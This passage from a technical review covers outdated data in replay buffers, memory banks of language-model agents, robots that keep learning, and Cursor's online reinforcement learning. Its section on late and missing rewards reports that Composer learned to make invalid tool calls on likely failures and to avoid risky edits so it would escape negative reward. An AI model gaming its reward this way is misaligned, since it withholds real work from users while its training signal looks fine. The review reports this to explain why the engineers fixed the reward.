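These ages aren't directly comparable, because how much the model changes per step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates. The average change in the log-probability of stored tokens would be a better common measure. *RLAX* and PACE already calculate a version of it.

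Simple replay gave no consistent gain over training without replay in any of the four studies that tested it. The successful methods combined replay with other changes, such as selecting more informative answers, returning to hard prompts or making additional updates. A useful control would be a second pass over the fresh answers, which adds updates without adding old data. If replay still did better than this control using the same amount of compute, the older answers would be more likely to explain the gain.

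These experiments also kept their tasks and sources of reward fixed, so they measure only policy staleness. If a tool changed, a ten-step limit would quickly remove outdated results. But it would also remove examples of any tool the agent hadn't used in the last ten steps, so it offers little protection against forgetting how to use that tool. FreshPER would still give an old success 37% of its original priority after 500 steps. BAPO would adapt better because the model answers its stored prompts again using the current tool.

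## What happens to stored experience in agents already in use?

Some language-model agents reuse past tasks without further training. They keep completed tasks in a memory bank, retrieve the ones most like the current task, and give them to the model as examples. Robots that keep learning after deployment more often use a replay buffer, while some online services train on the last few hours of user activity and then discard it. Outdated records cause the same problem in all these systems, but the effects appear at different speeds.

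### Agents that retrieve past tasks

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how rules for adding and deleting records affect three agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about patients' health records. It retrieves four past tasks for each of 2,392 questions.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It retrieves one past task for each of 2,000 traffic situations.
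- CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. It retrieves three past tasks for each of 1,200 samples of network traffic.

The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored with that task. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. This behavior helps if the stored output is right, but it can lead to error propagation, in which the agent copies a wrong output, stores the result and copies it again later.

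Replacing AgentDriver's stored paths with the correct ones, while leaving everything else the same, immediately improved its performance. The agent with correct paths had an advantage over a second agent that used its own paths. That advantage grew when the second agent stored every task, but shrank when it stored only good paths.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules.

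| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial 100 or 180 records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add tasks that a language model judges successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add tasks that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Match the answer, and delete records with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Match the answer, and delete records with poor results or little use | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

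The deletion rule for poor results addresses what Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay, where records closely match new tasks but make poor examples for them. It deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it about five times and the average result of those tasks is below a threshold. The rule for little use deletes records that the agent has retrieved at most once, or not at all, in the last 200 or 300 tasks. With both rules, the health-records agent kept 248 records instead of 1,012.

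The published formula for the combined rule deletes only records that fail both tests. But in every experiment, the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, so the software probably deleted records that failed either test.

Xiong and colleagues recommend being strict about which records to add, and deleting records based on past results if the agent has a reliable judge. Their strict judge stood in for human review by comparing outputs with known answers, which an agent in use rarely has. When a language model judged both additions and deletions, deleting records with poor results lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the judge removed useful records.

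The agents also received the tasks in three groups, one after another. Those with strict selection coped well, but this tested a change in the mix of tasks. The right answer to each task stayed the same, so no record became outdated the way a stored transition does when a motor wears.

### Why one outdated record can matter more

A language-model agent's memory bank, like a replay buffer, stores experience, selects some of it and eventually discards the rest. But outdated experience can matter more in a memory bank, because a single retrieved record can determine what the agent does next, while one outdated transition among a million others in a replay buffer has little effect. AgentDriver retrieves only one record, so if that record is outdated, the agent has no current example to use.

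Deletion also works faster in a memory bank. Storing a record there doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it ends its influence on the agent at once, unless the agent has already stored outputs copied from it.

Storing only successes can hide a change from an agent. Suppose a language model dispatches the factory cart and stores only deliveries that earn at least 2. Its memory contains deliveries to bay A that earned 4. After the payoff falls to 1, the model doesn't store new deliveries to A, so no record in its memory contradicts the old ones.

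Deleting records with poor results would eventually solve this, but it would be slow for records with a long history of success. The strict rule for EHRAgent deletes a record when its average success falls to 70% or lower. If a record has led to 100 successes, it takes 43 failures in a row to bring the average that low ($100/143 \approx 0.70$). Averaging over only the last ten uses would remove the record after three failures. But a record that works 90% of the time would have a 7% chance of failing at least three times in any given ten uses, and so being deleted. Xiong and colleagues didn't test a shorter average, so these effects are inferred from the formula.

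*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests outdated memories more directly, using 400 scenarios in which new information invalidates something the agent remembers about a user. Its 1,200 questions check whether the agent notices the change, rejects questions based on the old facts, and acts on the new facts without a reminder. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in questions and had trouble recognising that one change could invalidate related memories. For example, a user who moves to another city probably needs a new dentist as well.

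*PACMI* (2026) tests chains of this kind in 100 cases. In each case, a second memory depends on a first, a third depends on the second, and new evidence undermines the chain. For the cart, the chain might be that bay A yields 4, so A is the best bay, so the morning schedule should send the cart there. Each case also includes a related memory that is still valid, a similar one that the evidence doesn't affect, and an unrelated one, to detect agents that discard too much. Some questions are about the past, and an agent can't answer them from memory if it has deleted its outdated records instead of marking them as outdated.

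Both tests consist of questions about stored memories, so they don't measure how well an agent performs when it copies what it did in a past task after its tools or surroundings have changed.

### Robots that learn while they work

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran a version of DreamerV2 on physical robots without training it in simulation first. A four-legged robot learned to walk in an hour, and the researchers then began knocking it over with a pole. Within ten minutes, it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. A robot arm had learned at night to move objects between bins. Its performance collapsed when strong sunlight reached the camera at sunrise, but recovered in about five hours.

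The researchers didn't change the algorithm for either event, and both robots kept adding to their replay buffers. If the walking robot kept all its data, about 86% of its buffer still came from before the pushes by the time it had adapted to them. Those records probably did little harm because pushes don't change how the legs respond to the motors, so the records were still accurate. The arm's night images were also still accurate, and they looked different from the daytime ones, so its network could tell the two conditions apart. Neither case tests a buffer full of records that contradict current conditions.

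Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, trained DreamerV3 to drive a simulated car and then moved the agent to a physical one-tenth-scale model car. Once the agent had adapted, they put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip, so the old records no longer matched how the car drove. The agent retrains when its predictions or rewards become abnormal, and it leaves transitions from before the change out of the buffer.

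With socks on, the car sometimes spun out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. It adapted in about 10,000 steps by driving slightly slower. Domberg and Schildbach argue that an agent still training on old data might have taken longer to stop cornering too fast. Their argument agrees with the mixture calculations, but they didn't run the car with its old data kept, so the experiment can't show how much excluding it helped.

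Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, tested more severe damage. Their robot balances a puck on a platform that rests on six flexible actuators. Halfway through training, they buckled three of the actuators or cut through them with bolt cutters. Over five runs for each kind of damage, the robot ended up balancing the puck almost as well as an undamaged one. They don't report a recovery time, but training ended 5,000 steps, or about eight minutes, after the damage. They also don't say what the buffer contained. If it kept everything, half its data at the end of training came from before the damage.

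| Robot and change | Time to recover | Approximate steps | Data from before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot: pushes | 10 minutes | 12,000 | Buffer kept growing |
| Robot arm: sunlight | 5 hours | 9,000 | Buffer kept growing |
| Soft platform: damaged actuators | At most 8 minutes | At most 5,000 | Not reported |
| Model car: move from simulation | 8 minutes to drive steadily, 33 to match its simulated reward | 10,000 and 40,000 | Left out |
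| Model car: socks on rear wheels | 8 minutes | 10,000 | Left out |

The recovery times differ much more than the numbers of steps because the walking robot and the car act 20 times a second, while the arm acts about once every two seconds. The tasks are different, and all the results except the platform results appear to come from single runs, so the similarity in steps may be a coincidence. Still, an operator predicting recovery time should start with how often the machine acts.

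A first-in-first-out buffer of one million transitions holds old data for about 14 hours at 20 steps a second and 23 days at one step every two seconds. All the robots in the table recovered well before a buffer of that size would have replaced its contents.

*Cloud-Edge Training Architecture for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier system that also began with an empty replay memory when it moved from simulation to hardware, in this case a physical pendulum. The controller collected real data before training its value estimates, and waited longer before changing its policy because early errors in the values could have spoiled the policy. The designers suspected that simulated records would mislead the controller if the simulation was poor, but they left testing this for later.

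Yang and colleagues found that discarding old data helped after large permanent changes but hurt when earlier conditions returned. They propose measuring how well age separates outdated transitions from accurate ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen outdated transition is older than a randomly chosen accurate one. This probability is 1 after a single permanent change and 0.5 if age is unrelated to accuracy. For the cart whose grease stiffens in winter, it could be close to zero in early December, because the accurate transitions from last winter are older than the outdated ones from summer. Deleting the oldest transitions would then remove the accurate ones first.

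Nobody labels outdated transitions for a robot in use, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether an estimate from the robot's own data could guide the choice after permanent changes. Agents may not need to keep everything, even when old conditions matter. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) proves that a limited number of summaries from past deployments can be enough to keep the average loss low, under assumptions that include independent sampling.

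### Services that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, avoids old data by collecting new data quickly. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

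$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns more by showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

The training method is on-policy, like PPO, so after each update Cursor has to release the new model and see how users respond. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step, and 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the main gain was fewer unwanted ones.

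Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code over several steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

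The reason for this speed is policy staleness. Jackson and colleagues say that training on data from older versions of the model would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fresh data also protect against changes in the environment. If a popular software library changes, examples of the old version leave the training data within hours, although the model's weights may still reflect them.

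Few operators have enough users to copy this. According to Verwimp and colleagues, companies usually retrain a model from scratch on all past and new data. This keeps rare examples in the training set, but it keeps outdated ones too, and new data dilutes them only slowly, as in a replay buffer that never discards anything.

### The interval before an agent recovers

An agent can lose a lot of reward while old data still influence it, even if it performs well in the end. If the model car earns 20% less reward for eight minutes, it loses as much as it would by standing still for about 1.6 minutes. A serious crash might not be visible in that average. Domberg and Schildbach note that a reinforcement-learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. At least one of their simulated four-legged robots never recovered from a damaged leg, and they stopped its training.

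Domberg and Schildbach suggest setting minimum safety requirements, such as a robot being able to keep its balance. They also suggest that a damaged inspection robot might adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. By inference, a factory could cap the speed of its carts until their performance returns to normal. They didn't test any of these measures.

### Late and missing rewards

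Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less often and changed the reward. Cursor has therefore used both fixes, although it hasn't published a controlled test of either.

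Late rewards could cause a similar bias. Composer now gets feedback within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. If a company closes each batch after five hours, quick tasks will be overrepresented, and some rewards will arrive after a new version has replaced the model that did the task. Operators could store unfinished tasks separately, labeled with the model version, until the outcome is known. They should also not record a missing reward as zero, because the trainer would treat it as a real result. Both suggestions are inferences.

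### Records without a time or a context

The pendulum's designers removed the timestamp from each stored transition because off-policy learning doesn't need it, which is reasonable in a fixed environment. But after the environment changes, an engineer without timestamps can't separate old records from new ones unless the buffer preserves their order. Storing an eight-byte timestamp with each of a million transitions takes only eight megabytes.

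Recording only the time of each transition may not be enough when several machines share their data. If carts wear at different rates, as in the transport system that Störck and colleagues describe, a transition from a cart with a new motor may be misleading for a cart with a worn one, even on the same day. Recording the machine, its latest repair and the software version as well would let engineers separate such data. This is also an inference, although the StarCraft experiments with fingerprints showed that simple labels can help a network learn from mixed data.

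### False alarms and missed changes

If an agent discards old data whenever it detects a change, it will delete accurate records after a false alarm. Domberg and Schildbach count a reading as abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations from the recent average. If readings were independent and normally distributed, about one in 370 would cross that limit by chance, or one every 18 seconds at the car's 20 readings a second. Successive readings overlap, so false alarms would actually come in clusters, but one abnormal reading still shouldn't be enough to empty a buffer.

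The detector could also miss a real change. The socks made the car's turning much harder to predict, but this hardly affected the average prediction error across all the car's sensors. Checking each sensor separately would make such a change easier to detect but would also cause more false alarms.

In experiments, discarding accurate data has made agents perform worse. Yang and colleagues' walking machine did worse with only its newest transitions when nothing had changed, and Xiong and colleagues' agents did worse on two of three tasks when an unreliable judge deleted records. It would be safer to remove suspect records from the training data but keep a copy, then restore them if the alarm proves false. None of these studies tested that rule, and it may conflict with privacy law. Verwimp and colleagues note that people in Europe can have a right to the removal of their personal data, and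 that household robots can record private images.

### Rare records that matter for safety

Deletion rules based on age or use tend to remove records of rare events. The rule for EHRAgent deletes a record that has gone unused for 200 tasks. If the agent needs a record once in every 1,000 tasks on average, there is an 82% chance that it won't need that record in a given 200 ($0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$). An agent may therefore lose a record of a dangerous drug interaction or a child running into the road just because such events are rare.

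In Isele and Cosgun's simulation, a car was better at retaining a right turn it had practised briefly when its memory covered different situations evenly. That result supports reserving some memory for unusual situations, but the simulated intersections didn't change over time. Even a protected record can become outdated. If a cart's brakes wear, an old record of an emergency stop will show a shorter stopping distance than the cart can now achieve. Engineers should therefore repeat such stops under controlled conditions after a repair or a detected change, and replace the old records. The recommendation to combine protection with retesting is an inference.

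Cursor protects Composer's existing skills without replay by testing each new version before release and holding it back if performance has dropped significantly. Other operators could include rare emergencies in such a test to find out whether an agent has forgotten how to respond. To teach it again, they would still need accurate records or a way to create new ones.
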